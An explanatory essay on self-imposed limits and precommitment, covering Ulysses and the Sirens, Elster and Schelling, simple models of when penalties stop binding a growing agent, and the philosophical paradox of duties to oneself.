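# Self-imposed limits on a powerful agent: how long they last and what makes them binding

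## Limits, who sets them and who can lift them

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that an agent places on its own later conduct. States renounce weapons, rulers promise not to tax without consent, companies pledge to hold back a product, and people swear off cigarettes. Writers on the subject most often cite Ulysses tied to the mast, from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*.

Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and live. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast with a bond he cannot break, to lash the rope's ends to the mast, and to bind him tighter if he begs for release. Then he stops their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he signals to the crew with a frown to set him free. They row faster, and two of them, Eurylochus and Perimedes,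 add stronger bonds. The men untie him only when the ship is out of earshot.

The rope holds Ulysses because he cannot untie it himself and because his crew, who could, have orders to ignore him. Crews normally obey their captain's latest command, so without those orders they would untie him as soon as he signaled. While the ship passes the Sirens, the crew holds the *power of release*, the ability to lift a limit, in his place.

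### Precommitment and its means

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the standard case, called this *precommitment*. According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster def
ines it as acting at one time so that the agent loses at least one later option and gains none. Without the ropes, Ulysses could later make for the Sirens or stay aboard. Once tied, he can only stay aboard. Elster also required the binding act to be easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without it. Ulysses meets this condition because standing still to be tied is easier than hearing the song untied and sailing on.

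The definition compares the options an agent has at a later time with those it would have had at that time without the earlier step, not with the options it had before. An agent whose *reach*, the range of things it can affect or bring under its power, is growing may therefore have far more options next year than it has today and still have precommitted, provided it would have had even more without the earlier step.

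A decision alone does not count as a limit, because it removes no options. If Ulysses resolves to sail on but is not tied to the mast, he can still do everything he could do before. Verbeek thinks Elster gives decisions too little credit. In his view, someone with grounds to distrust his judgment at the moment of temptation has a reason to stick to what he decided earlier. But Verbeek agrees that the other course remains open. In his example, someone who has decided not to stop at a bar on the way home from the office would be irrational to enter it, but is still able to.

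Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, later gave a wider list of the ways people bind themselves: they remove options, make them more costly, make them available only after a delay, or keep themselves ignorant that the options exist. Most of this list fits the original definition poorly, since a fine, for example, leaves the forbidden act in the set and only makes it worse. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, explains the difference with a payoff matrix, the grid in which game theorists write what each player gets from each combination of choices. Removing an option deletes a row or column, while imposing a cost leaves the grid intact and lowers some of the numbers. His example of removal is Hernán Cortés, who sank his boats so that neither he nor his men could withdraw. His example of a cost is a man who wants to lose weight and signs a paper letting his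 boss cut his wage by 5% for every extra kilo he gains in a month.

Some limits work by delaying a decision. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling points to laws that require a waiting period or allow marriage licenses to be issued only in the daytime. Such rules stop an impulse that lasts an evening, but not a change of mind that outlasts the wait.

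People usually don't want fewer options, but they sometimes have reason to. Schelling describes two travelers booking hotel rooms, both of whom expect to want to watch the late movie. One asks for a room with a television. The other, for the same reason, asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The second traveler has a problem of *time-inconsistency*, meaning that he prefers one plan beforehand and another when the moment arrives. Elster also lists passion and lasting changes of preference among the reasons for self-binding. Sánchez-Cuenca adds a reason that involves other people. If they can foresee that someone will have an incentive to break a promise, they will not rely on it. The promisor can give them grounds to believe it by making a breach impossible or damaging to himself. Sovereigns who want lenders to trust them have this problem even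 when no passion sways them.

### Setting a limit and lifting it

Who set a limit does not determine who can lift it, though people often confuse the two. An agent may set a limit alone, several parties may agree on it, or an outsider may impose it by force. In each case, the agent may or may not be able to lift it later without anyone's permission. All these combinations occur in ordinary life.

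| Who set the limit | The agent can lift it alone | The agent cannot lift it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | A New Year's resolution | Signing up to a fixed-term ban on one's own online gambling |
| Several parties by agreement | A stay at a weight-loss camp | Enlistment in the army |
| An outsider by force | Mittens that a parent ties on a child old enough to untie them | House arrest |

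Resolutions are the weakest of these limits. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, was sure that more people quit smoking on New Year's Day than on any other day, and called January "a month for recidivism too". The gambling ban is also a private choice, but the gambler gives up the power to lift it, which someone who makes a resolution keeps. GAMSTOP, a British service for people who want to stop gambling online, offers minimum terms of six months, one year or five years, and according to GAMSTOP's *History*, nobody can remove their own exclusion during the term.

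In the middle row, the camp and the army both begin with a voluntary agreement. Under American law as Schelling described it in 1982, a guest at a "fat farm" could not authorize the management to hold him when he asked to go. He could agree to pay no fee unless they kept him, but they could not block the door, and he could not sue them afterwards for letting him out. Nor could he write a will that he was unable to change. A recruit has no such exit, because the army has an interest of its own in the contract and the law protects that interest. Schelling's general point is that a promise needs an addressee, and the addressee can always release the promisor. When the two are the same person, release is available whenever he feels like it. (Hobbes had drawn the blunter conclusion that a man bound only to himself is not bound.)

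House arrest can serve the same purpose as a resolution, though it is about as far from one as a limit can get. Schelling repeats a story from the critic George Steiner, who was amazed by the shelf of books that the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács had written. Lukács told him how one gets work done: "House arrest, Steiner, house arrest!" A limit set by an outsider may thus suit the person under it very well. It may also be easy to escape, as the mittens show. The parent ties them on, but once the child can untie the knot, they stay on only as long as the child leaves them alone.

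Ulysses belongs in the top right-hand cell, but he has handed the power of release to other people, so his limit is only as firm as their willingness to refuse him. The same goes for a smoker who asks a friend to keep his cigarettes from him. Schelling asks what the friend should do if he has promised to ignore any cancellation and the smoker, now desperate, cancels the request. If the friend gives in, the smoker has in practice kept the power of release all along, though he had to beg to use it.

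Scholars confuse the two questions as well. In *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions as precommitments, Rothwell argues that both defenders and critics of the idea mistakenly assume that a commitment is real only if the agent imposed it on itself. The table gives some support to this argument, since house arrest is binding even though someone else imposes it, while a resolution is self-imposed and binds nobody.

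Limits also differ in whom they restrict. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes committing oneself to a rule from being committed by what the rule requires. Suppose a devout government writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. It has made the rule hard for later governments to remove, but the rule restricts shopkeepers, so on Sunday trading the government has exercised authority over others. If it instead writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms, it restricts itself, because it might later want to pay such subsidies. Elster came to think that restricting others in this way is common in politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdraws much of his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding and points out that Ulysses also restricted his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

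### Binding and lasting

A *binding constraint* is a limit that would hold even if the agent came to want it lifted, because lifting it is impossible, needs another's consent or would leave the agent worse off overall. "Want" here means desire before any penalty is considered: a dieter who would lose 5% of his wages for eating cake still wants the cake, but leaves it because of the penalty. A *revocable deferral* is a postponement that the agent can easily end whenever it chooses, as when someone announces that he is off cigarettes "for now" but keeps a packet in the drawer.

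When a limit holds because lifting it requires a sacrifice, let g be what the agent would gain by going past the limit, and c what it would have to give up to lift it. The limit binds while c is greater than g. If c is close to zero, the limit is a revocable deferral. Both quantities can change while the wording of the limit stays the same. A wage cut of 5% a kilo may restrain a clerk, but will probably stop restraining him once he inherits a fortune. Sunken boats are less sensitive to such changes, because wanting them back more doesn't raise them.

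The gambling ban becomes a revocable deferral on a known date, the day its minimum term expires. Until then, the gambler cannot end it by paying, arguing or clicking. According to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it*, the exclusion then stays in place for seven more years unless the person requests a code and makes a free phone call to end it. The gambler still has no access to the sites, but can lift the ban this way at any time during those years.

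The same holds for the rules that govern rulers. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in a passage reproduced in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, observe that rules a sovereign can readily revise have very different economic effects from the same rules when nobody can revise them. A lender can read a law to learn what the king may do today, but has to find out who can change it to know what the king may do next year.

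Schelling's 1980 essay uses a thought experiment to show how much the power to lift a limit can matter. A man will suffer intense pain for thirty minutes. After the first five he can stop it by pressing a button, but if he does, the ordeal starts again the next day, and every day after that until he endures the full thirty minutes. Schelling suspects that many people, perhaps most, would press the button every time, forever. A friend who got the chance would disconnect the button, and the man would thank him afterwards. While the button works, the man's resolve to sit through the pain only defers relief, and he can revoke it. Disconnecting the button makes the resolve binding, so he is free after half an hour.

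We cannot infer from any of this how long a limit will last. A limit's *durability* is how long an agent in fact observes it, and its *bindingness* is whether the agent would still observe it if it wanted to exceed it. A man who has never drunk alcohol because he dislikes the taste may abstain for sixty years. His abstinence is durable, but nothing binds him to it, since he could start drinking if his tastes changed. Verbeek describes a similar Ulysses, who prefers to be home with Penelope both before and while he passes the bar, and who therefore has no need to decide anything in advance. For Sánchez-Cuenca, a plan that everyone already wants to follow is not a commitment, because it changes nobody's options. By contrast, the limit on the Ulysses of the *Odyssey* bound him completely but lasted only until the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens.

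A long record of restraint is weak evidence that a limit is binding the agent. A man who has not drunk for sixty years may dislike alcohol, or he may have a locked cellar and no key. His record only starts to show which is true once he wants a drink. Until then, an observer can check who holds the key and what it would take to get it.

This makes comparing chosen limits with imposed ones harder than it looks. Chosen limits may plausibly last longer, because the agent had its own reasons for them, whereas someone who lives under another's rule has a standing reason to get rid of it. It is equally plausible that they last less long, because whoever chose a limit can often lift it, while someone under an imposed limit often can't. Comparing a resolution with house arrest tells us little about either argument, since the two differ both in who set the limit and in who can lift it. A fair comparison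 stays within a single column of the table, so that who can lift the limit is held fixed. Even then, people who already dislike drink are the most likely to pledge to avoid it, so their good record would make the pledge look more effective than it is.

Two questions need separate answers: whether limits that agents set for themselves last longer than limits that others force on them, and whether anything binds an agent that can lift its own limit. The arguments come from philosophy, law, game theory, international relations and AI research. The evidence to test them comes from experiments, comparisons across many states, the histories of particular limits and the conduct of AI companies.

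## What keeps a limit in place as the agent grows stronger

The best argument for self-imposed limits applies to an agent that is growing stronger. A limit imposed by an outsider has to be backed by a penalty, and the penalty loses force as the agent gains strength. A parent can threaten to stop a ten-year-old's pocket money, but the threat has no force once the child earns a salary. The same seems to be true of countries. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who observe that sanctions usually work better against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries. A country that becomes rich and powerful can therefore expect sanctions to lose their effect on it.

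People also have a reason to look for ways round a limit that someone else imposed. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models how regulators deal with firms. In the model, cooperation depends partly on whether firms care enough about future dealings with the enforcers to give up the quick profit from evasion. A firm that expects to be too big to punish in five years has less reason to care. By contrast, a vegetarian who chose her limit on principle, because she thinks it wrong to kill animals, doesn't look for loopholes, and a pay rise gives her no new reason to eat meat.

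How far this protects the limit depends on how deeply the agent holds the principle. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguishes two results of a strict upbringing. Some people's tastes change, so they no longer want to squander their pay. Others only learn to act prudently and occasionally lapse into "splurges, binges, and extravagances", though between lapses an observer can't tell them from the first group.

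### When the gain overtakes the cost

A limit binds while the agent would lose more by lifting it (c) than it would gain by going past it (g). Downs and colleagues apply much the same condition to treaties. A punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation would benefit it, regardless of how much the violation hurts the other side.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by going past its limit, and this gain grows by 20% a period as the agent's reach expands. The limit could be backed in one of three ways. An outsider could threaten a penalty that starts at 30 and shrinks by 10% a period as the agent outgrows the outsider. The agent could stand to lose a forfeit of 50 if it goes past the limit. Or the limit could rest only on the agent's values, which have a 5% chance of changing in each period.

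| Period | Gain from going past the limit | Outsider's penalty | Fixed forfeit | Chance that the values have not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 50 | 100% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 50 | 86% |
| 4 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 50 | 81% |
| 8 | 43.0 | 12.9 | 50 | 66% |
| 9 | 51.6 | 11.6 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 383.4 | 3.6 | 50 | 36% |

The outsider's penalty fails in period 4 and the forfeit fails in period 9. *Foreclosure* makes an action impossible instead of penalizing it, as Cortés did to retreat by scuttling his boats. This kind of limit never fails, because the agent cannot get the option back, whatever it gives up.

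Bigger penalties delay failure only briefly. Doubling the outsider's penalty from 30 to 60 moves the failure from period 4 to period 7, and doubling the forfeit to 100 moves it from period 9 to period 13. If the outsider catches only half of all violations, an agent that weighs the odds faces an expected penalty of 15 instead of 30, and the limit fails in period 2. For the limit to last, the penalty has to grow as fast as the agent's gain from breaking it. Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, suggest a penalty that at least grows with the size of the breach, in which a government would promise to pay the holders of a special bond $1 for every dollar of its budget deficit.

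Strict limits are harder to enforce than mild ones because they forbid more of what the agent wants. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, both go back to high tariffs for a number of periods. The threat of two such periods can enforce a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat to abandon the treaty forever can enforce a cut of no more than 37.19%.

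Values avoid this problem, since an agent that doesn't want to go past the limit has nothing to gain by it. But values can change. If the chance of that is 5% in each period, the limit has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods (0.95^20). *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) uses similar arithmetic for central banks. In its model, each central banker keeps her own promises, but in every period there is a fixed chance that a successor takes over and drops them. A promise lasts on average one divided by that chance, or 20 periods at 5%.

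The penalty and the forfeit fail because of a *power shift*, a change in relative strength that makes breaking a pledge more rewarding or less risky. A limit that rests on values fails because of a *type shift*, a change in what the agent wants or in who decides for it. An agent that has the values can partly insure against a type shift by also putting up the forfeit of 50. If its values change in period 5, the limit still holds because the forfeit exceeds the gain. From period 9 on, the forfeit is no longer enough, and the limit depends on the agent's values alone.

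These numbers support a narrower claim than that chosen limits last longer. Only the outsider's penalty depends on who set the limit, since outsiders can also burn boats and hold deposits. That penalty fails because the example assumes the outsider falls behind. An outsider that also grew by 20% a period could keep its penalty above the gain indefinitely, and one that sees itself falling behind may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

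Assuming a constant 5% chance of a change in each period also overstates how long the agent with values is likely to keep its limit. By period 20 it turns down a gain 38 times as large as the one it turned down at the start, and many people who would refuse a small bribe would think longer about a large one. If the chance of a change rises to 10% after the tenth period, the chance of the limit lasting 20 periods drops to 21%. When the change comes through a successor, the limit is no longer self-imposed in any useful sense, because the new ruler did not make it and has the same motive to get round it as anyone under an outsider's rule.

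### Temptation and notice periods

An agent may also lift a limit when neither its strength nor its values have changed. Strotz asked whether a person who makes the best spending plan he can will later follow it, even if everything turns out as he expected. Generally he won't, because he cares less about things further in the future, and those things get closer as time passes. In Strotz's example, a person might value drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, which doesn't depend on today's date. But he might also value it more as the day gets closer, and then a plan he made in March will look wrong in September.

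Strotz proved that a plan is safe from this only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each further period of delay takes off the same proportion of an outcome's value. Such a person gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956. He supposed that most people are born discounting differently and overvalue whatever is close at hand. Time-inconsistency also has sources other than discounting. Shefrin (2025), surveying how economists treat changes of mind, includes people who decide beforehand which risks they will accept and then decide otherwise as events unfold, like a gambler who plans to stop after losing $100 but plays on.

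Suppose an agent counts every future payoff at half its value, however far off. If it lifts its limit, it gains 10 now and loses 15 next period. It counts the loss as 7.5, so it lifts the limit. With a notice period, the agent must announce its decision and wait one period before acting on it. The gain then arrives next period and the loss one period later. The agent counts them as 5 and 7.5, so it leaves the limit in place.

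| Agent | Without notice | With one period's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every future payoff once | Gain 10, cost 7.5: lifts the limit | Gain 5, cost 7.5: keeps it |
| Halves payoffs again for each further period | Gain 10, cost 7.5: lifts the limit | Gain 5, cost 3.75: lifts it after the wait |
| Halves every future payoff once, and now puts the cost at 6 instead of 15 | Gain 10, cost 3: lifts the limit | Gain 5, cost 3: lifts it after the wait |

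The notice period stops an agent from lifting the limit only if the agent halves every future payoff once, however distant, and still estimates the cost at 15. An agent that halves payoffs again for each period of delay discounts at a constant rate, so waiting doesn't change its choice. An agent that now thinks the cost is only 6 has changed its mind permanently, so one period of notice just keeps the limit in place for one more period.

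Strong emotion is a different case, because a furious man who gives notice will probably have calmed down by the time it expires. The delay helps if the rule makes him confirm his decision at the end. Elster (2007) says in *Explaining Social Behavior* that emotions tend to fade quickly, but that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counter passion, perhaps because they lack the means.

In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson models an asset whose owner must start a sale one period before receiving the proceeds. He suggests that financial innovation may have caused the decline in American savings rates by making such assets easier to turn into cash, which removed a way for people to commit themselves to saving. An agent that must give notice before lifting a limit may find similar ways around the wait as it grows stronger. It could also give notice immediately, before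 it has any wish to act, and renew the notice each time it expires. It would then always be free to lift the limit at once, unless it lost something by giving notice.

Leaving aside risk and uncertainty, Strotz was willing to let people bind themselves as long as the binding began a couple of years later. He trusted "Mr. Smith" to weigh 1960 against 1970, but worried about decisions that bring satisfaction now at the expense of the future. But austerity that starts later is easy to promise, as Strotz knew. He mentions that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted, which he thought enticed men who wanted the security of the army but did not want it right away.

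A waiting period can also help other people judge a request for release. Krzysztof Pelc, an Oxford professor of international relations and author of the 2026 essay *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. While the Sirens are singing, the crew can only go by his earlier orders. If he still wants to return to the Sirens a month later, when he can no longer hear them, the crew has some evidence that he means it.

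### Limits the agent would have kept anyway

The main objection to the case for chosen limits is that agents tend to choose limits they expect to want to keep, so an agent with a good record of keeping its limits might have kept them without being bound.

A pledge to stop drinking can look very successful even if it has no effect on anyone. Suppose 50 of 100 drinkers will stop this year whether or not they sign, and the other 50 won't. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second sign, then a year later 80% of the signers will be sober, against 20% of those who didn't sign.

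Governments rarely spend time negotiating treaties that they will keep breaking, so their compliance may show only that they chose treaties that were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do nothing except earn music teachers more money. But her own district's orchestras have probably switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

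To correct for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Any limit can be tested the same way, by comparing what it allows with an estimate of what the agent would have done had it never accepted the limit. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the situation at signing or on the trend before it, and concede that both methods are crude.

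The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a growing agent. Suppose a state with 100 warships promises never to have more than 120. The promise requires no change to the fleet it has on the day it signs. But if the state has been adding five ships a year, it would reach 120 in year 4 and 150 in year 10, so by then the promise keeps its fleet 30 ships smaller. If it has been adding only two a year, it would not reach 120 until year 10, and ten years of perfect compliance would not show whether the promise binds. The trend can also mislead, since a state may promise restraint because it has already decided to slow down. Researchers can judge a limit's effect more reliably when chance determines who gets one, as in some field trials of *commitment devices*, the deposits and other arrangements people use to bind themselves.

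Selection can also hide a real effect. People who know they have weak self-control have the most use for a binding limit. If they are the ones who sign a sobriety pledge, they may stay sober no more often than other drinkers, even though many would have done far worse without it.

The objection weakens claims about what makes limits binding more than claims about how long they last. If agents keep chosen limits because they choose ones they like, the limits are still durable. But this gives no reason to expect a reluctant agent to keep a limit longer if someone persuades it to "choose" one.

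### The price of binding

Foreclosing an option removes the temptation to take it, yet people do this less than one might expect. Strotz's explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Governments hesitate to commit themselves for a related reason. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) point out that the more firmly a government commits to an exchange rate rule, the more it loses by departing from it, and that this is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

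Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much freedom a person should leave himself. A saver will have to divide a sum of money between spending and saving. When he does, he will learn how urgently he needs the money, which nobody else can observe, and he will also want to spend more than he now thinks wise. He would do best to fix the amount in advance if he expected no new information, and to leave himself completely free if he expected no temptation.

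Before he chooses, he wants to maximize θU(s) + W(k). Here s is what he spends, k is what he saves, U and W measure the satisfaction he gets from each, and θ is the urgency of his need. When he chooses, he maximizes θU(s) + βW(k) instead. Because β is less than 1, he gives the future less weight than he wanted to beforehand, and the smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to spend.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving. For a wide class of distributions of θ, he needs no other limit and can safely choose to save any amount above the minimum. This is because a tempted person with need θ chooses exactly as an untempted person with need θ/β would. Suppose needs range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. With a need of 1, he spends like an untempted person with a need of 1.25, an amount that a real need could justify. With a need of 1.3,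 he spends as if his need were 1.625, which is above the maximum. No real need would justify spending that much, so he loses nothing by ruling it out beforehand.

If the sum is 100 and both kinds of satisfaction are logarithmic, the best minimum is 44.4. He can choose how much to save above it when his need is below 1, and the minimum binds in the other half of cases. In the most urgent case he ought to save 40 and would save only 34.8 if left to himself, but the rule makes him save 44.4. The rule thus makes him save too much when he most needs the money, but it protects him in the other cases. Stronger temptation leaves him less freedom. At a β of 0.6 the minimum rises to 48.3 and binds in 86% of cases, and at 0.5 it reaches 50 and he never chooses to save more.

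Amador and colleagues extend the result to governments. A government knows more than its citizens about how much public spending is worth at a given time, but it also likes spending more than they do. Under the same condition, the best fiscal constitution simply caps spending and leaves the government free to choose any amount below the cap. The cap has to be crude because, as Halac and Yared observe in a study of fiscal rules, a constitution can't spell out what to do in every contingency.

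A limit that the agent can sometimes lift may work better than a fixed one, if someone can tell a real emergency from a pretext. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* models a setting where an audit can establish the agent's true situation, at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an *escape clause*. The agent acts as it likes up to the threshold. When the threshold is too tight, the escape clause lets it ask for an audit and then do what the situation calls for.

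Where nobody can check whether an agent really needs to break its limit, a penalty for breaking it can partly replace checking, since an agent in real need is more willing to accept the penalty. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, show that in the savings model a penalty for early withdrawal can be part of the best contract, even though the money is lost. They note that many depositors withdraw early despite the penalty, often because they suddenly need cash. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* describes a similar arrangement for central banks. A policymaker appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation, but can still dismiss him by accepting a penalty. The penalty protects the banker in ordinary times, but an extreme shock makes dismissal worthwhile for the policymaker, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed.

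A person who pledges a forfeit can also lower its expected cost by selling the right to collect it, as Abramowicz and Ayres propose. They imagine someone who has a 10% chance of losing thirty pounds in a year, and a 40% chance if he stands to lose $10,000. He would still fail 60% of the time, so the pledge costs him $6,000 on average. A buyer should therefore pay almost $6,000 for the right to collect. The pledger recovers most of his expected cost and still owes $10,000 if he fails. The buyer, unlike a friend looking after a smoker's cigarettes, loses money by letting him off.

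A limit that holds only some of the time may be enough for many purposes. In the simple monetary model that Schaumburg and Tambalotti use, a central bank can get most of the gains from commitment at fairly low levels of credibility, so it can benefit a good deal from promises that its successors will often drop. Such a limit helps little where a single breach does lasting harm, as when a recovering alcoholic takes one drink.

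A limit that allows exit in an emergency is harder to keep binding as the agent grows stronger. If the penalty for leaving is fixed at 50, an agent whose gain from leaving rises by 20% a period will have more to gain than lose by period 9, whether or not there is an emergency. A partly revocable limit therefore suits a growing agent only if the penalty rises along with the gain, or if someone the agent can't overrule decides whether the emergency is real.

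## Whether an agent that can release itself is bound

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal any that trouble him. The sovereign need not even repeal them first, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes ends with a general rule, "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*.

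Hobbes is right that a limit does not bind an agent that can lift it without penalty. But people keep promises that nobody could make them keep, because they think they have a duty to. An agent with a duty of this kind to itself would have a reason for restraint that does not depend on any penalty and would not weaken as the agent grew stronger. If Hobbes's argument works, though, an agent cannot have duties to itself.

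### The paradox of self-release

Immanuel Kant found the same difficulty in morality. Whoever imposes an obligation on someone can release him from it. If the two are the same person, he can release himself whenever he likes, so the duty doesn't bind him. Kant still believed in duties to oneself, and he tried to resolve the contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "I", the self that imposes the duty and the self that is under it.

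The philosopher Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959. Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out Singer's three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

The three premises seem harmless when one person owes a duty to another. If Anna owes Ben $5, Ben has a right to the money and can tell her to forget it, but Anna can't cancel the debt herself. Now suppose Anna owes it to herself to stop gambling. By the first premise, she has a right against herself. By the second, she can give up that right and so release herself, but by the third, she can't. Either one of the premises is false or Anna has no such duty.

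The argument applies only to duties that people *owe to* themselves, not to every duty *about* themselves. A man who promises a friend that he won't smoke this week has a duty about himself, but he owes it to the friend, who can release him. The paradox also doesn't apply to a state that promises its neighbor to limit its own navy, because the neighbor can release it.

Singer accepted that there are no duties to oneself. He thought that "I owe it to myself to take a holiday" is an emphatic way of saying that nothing forbids the holiday and that it would be foolish not to go. On his view, a promise to oneself just expresses a firm decision. This describes most New Year's resolutions well enough, but it fits a case in Schaab's *Binding Oneself* (2024) less well. Francis, a painter, finishes his masterpiece. His older brother, whose approval he has always wanted, ridicules it, so Francis destroys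 the painting and afterwards blames himself. Singer would have to say that Francis only regrets having been foolish. But Francis seems to think that he has wronged someone, and the only person he could have wronged is himself.

Some philosophers also defend promises to oneself. Allen Habib (2009) gives the example of a manager who promises a prize to whoever sells most, and then sells most himself. The manager seems to have promised himself the prize, just as he would have promised it to any other winner. Connie Rosati (2011) suggests that people who make promises to themselves stake their authority over themselves, meaning their ability to settle what they will do by making a decision. But the manager can cancel his own prize without wronging anyone, so the example shows at most that he made a promise, not that the promise binds him.

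### Duties that nobody can waive

The most popular reply to Singer agrees that people can't release themselves, but denies that duties to oneself come with a power of release. Kantians point out that a creditor can demand his money or waive the debt, but can't demand that the debtor pay out of love. No one can enforce or waive duties that call for the right motive, such as a duty to respect oneself. Muñoz objects that these look more like moral advice than duties. They also do little to explain pledges. A duty of self-respect rests on permanent facts about people, such as their ability to choose, so a gambler has it whether or not he has sworn off betting.

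In 1960, Daniel Kading pointed out that a promisee can't always release the promisor. The promisee may have died, promised not to grant a release, or transferred the right to grant one to a third party. Ulysses did something like the last of these when he told his crew to ignore him. But these cases don't answer Hobbes, because the promisor stays bound only while he lacks the power to release himself.

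Paul Schofield uses time to separate the self that is under a duty from the self that can waive it. A young smoker owes it to himself not to ruin his lungs, because he could fairly demand this from the point of view he will have in old age. He can't waive the duty today, since he doesn't yet occupy that point of view. Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, argues that this gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose surgery causes 100 units of pain now but prevents 600 units, spread evenly over ten later stages of the patient's life. Each later stage has only 60 units at risk. If each stage has its own claim, and nobody may add the claims together, the present stage's objection to the surgery is stronger than any later stage's objection to going without it. Having the surgery would then be at most a generous sacrifice, when it is really just sensible.

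Schofield's account can also count against binding oneself. He discusses Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who makes sure he can't fund conservative causes when he is older. On Schofield's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people owe it to themselves not to cripple their later choices in this way.

### Duties that last until someone waives them

Other philosophers reject Singer's third premise. G. A. Cohen, replying to Hobbes, held that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it. A sovereign who litters while a ban on littering is in force breaks the law, even though he could have repealed it that morning. Rosati makes the same point about promises. A promisee can release a promisor at any time, and nobody concludes from this that the promisor was never bound.

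Muñoz tests Hobbes's maxim in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the maxim becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, or whatever it is permissible to make permissible is already permissible. His counterexample is a state that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exemption. A man who may petition, and may bake once he is exempt, may still not be allowed to bake now, so the maxim is not a truth of logic.

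But being under a duty until one waives it may not amount to much. Muñoz concedes that a sovereign never has to give up anything he wants to obey the law. If he wants free sandwiches, he can decree that sovereigns eat for free. A ban on littering gives him no reason not to litter, only a reason not to litter without first changing the law. Muñoz thinks a waivable duty to oneself likewise counts only against acting without first waiving it.

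He defends this with an example involving two people. A man has promised a friend a lift from the airport, and knows the friend would gladly release him if he phoned to ask. Muñoz thinks the duty gives the man no reason to drive there. The force of a reason to do something can't depend on whether one does it, he argues, and this duty disappears if the man phones and stays home. Schaab answers that the duty depends on whether the man asks for release, not on whether he drives. If he stays home without phoning, the duty is still in force and he has broken it.

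Both seem partly right. The man can drive, he can phone and stay home, or he can stay home without a word. His duty rules out only the last, so Schaab is right that it restricts him. But it doesn't favor driving over phoning, so it gives little protection to a friend who wants the lift more than the phone call.

Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that people can release themselves from many of their duties to others. Paula owes her partner John sexual fidelity, but she can end the obligation by telling him she no longer wants it. Molina compares such an obligation to a lock with two keys, one for each of them. Until Paula uses hers, John can rightly blame her for an affair. The duty doesn't stop her from leaving him, but it does forbid a secret affair.

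### The detainee with the keys

Someone who owes a duty to himself has no other person to contact about waiving it. Muñoz argued in 2020 that a person who decides to harm himself thereby consents to the harm, and that his consent waives his duty not to do it. If so, he can never break the duty, because any attempt to break it also waives it. Schofield compares someone with a waivable duty to herself to "a detainee in possession of keys to her own handcuffs". She can choose whether to stay bound, unlike someone who owes a duty to another person.

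Kanygina replies that a person doesn't release himself from a duty just by deciding to do what it forbids. A drunk or confused person's consent doesn't release others from their duties to him, and she applies the same standard to releasing oneself. Release requires *reflective endorsement*, which means the person stands behind the desire he acts on when he considers it in light of his deeper commitments. She contrasts two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug. Bob, a medical student, does it in a fit of bravado, against his better judgment, and gets severe migraines. Saloni, the project's leading scientist, does it in full knowledge of the risks, because she has one test left and can't bear to wait for a volunteer. On Kanygina's account, Saloni has released herself from the duty not to cause herself needless harm, while Bob has broken it.

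Muñoz has since moved toward this view. In *Wronging Oneself* (2024), Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt hold that a person can waive a right against themselves only by a valid decision, and that a decision is invalid if the person is incompetent, coerced or badly informed.

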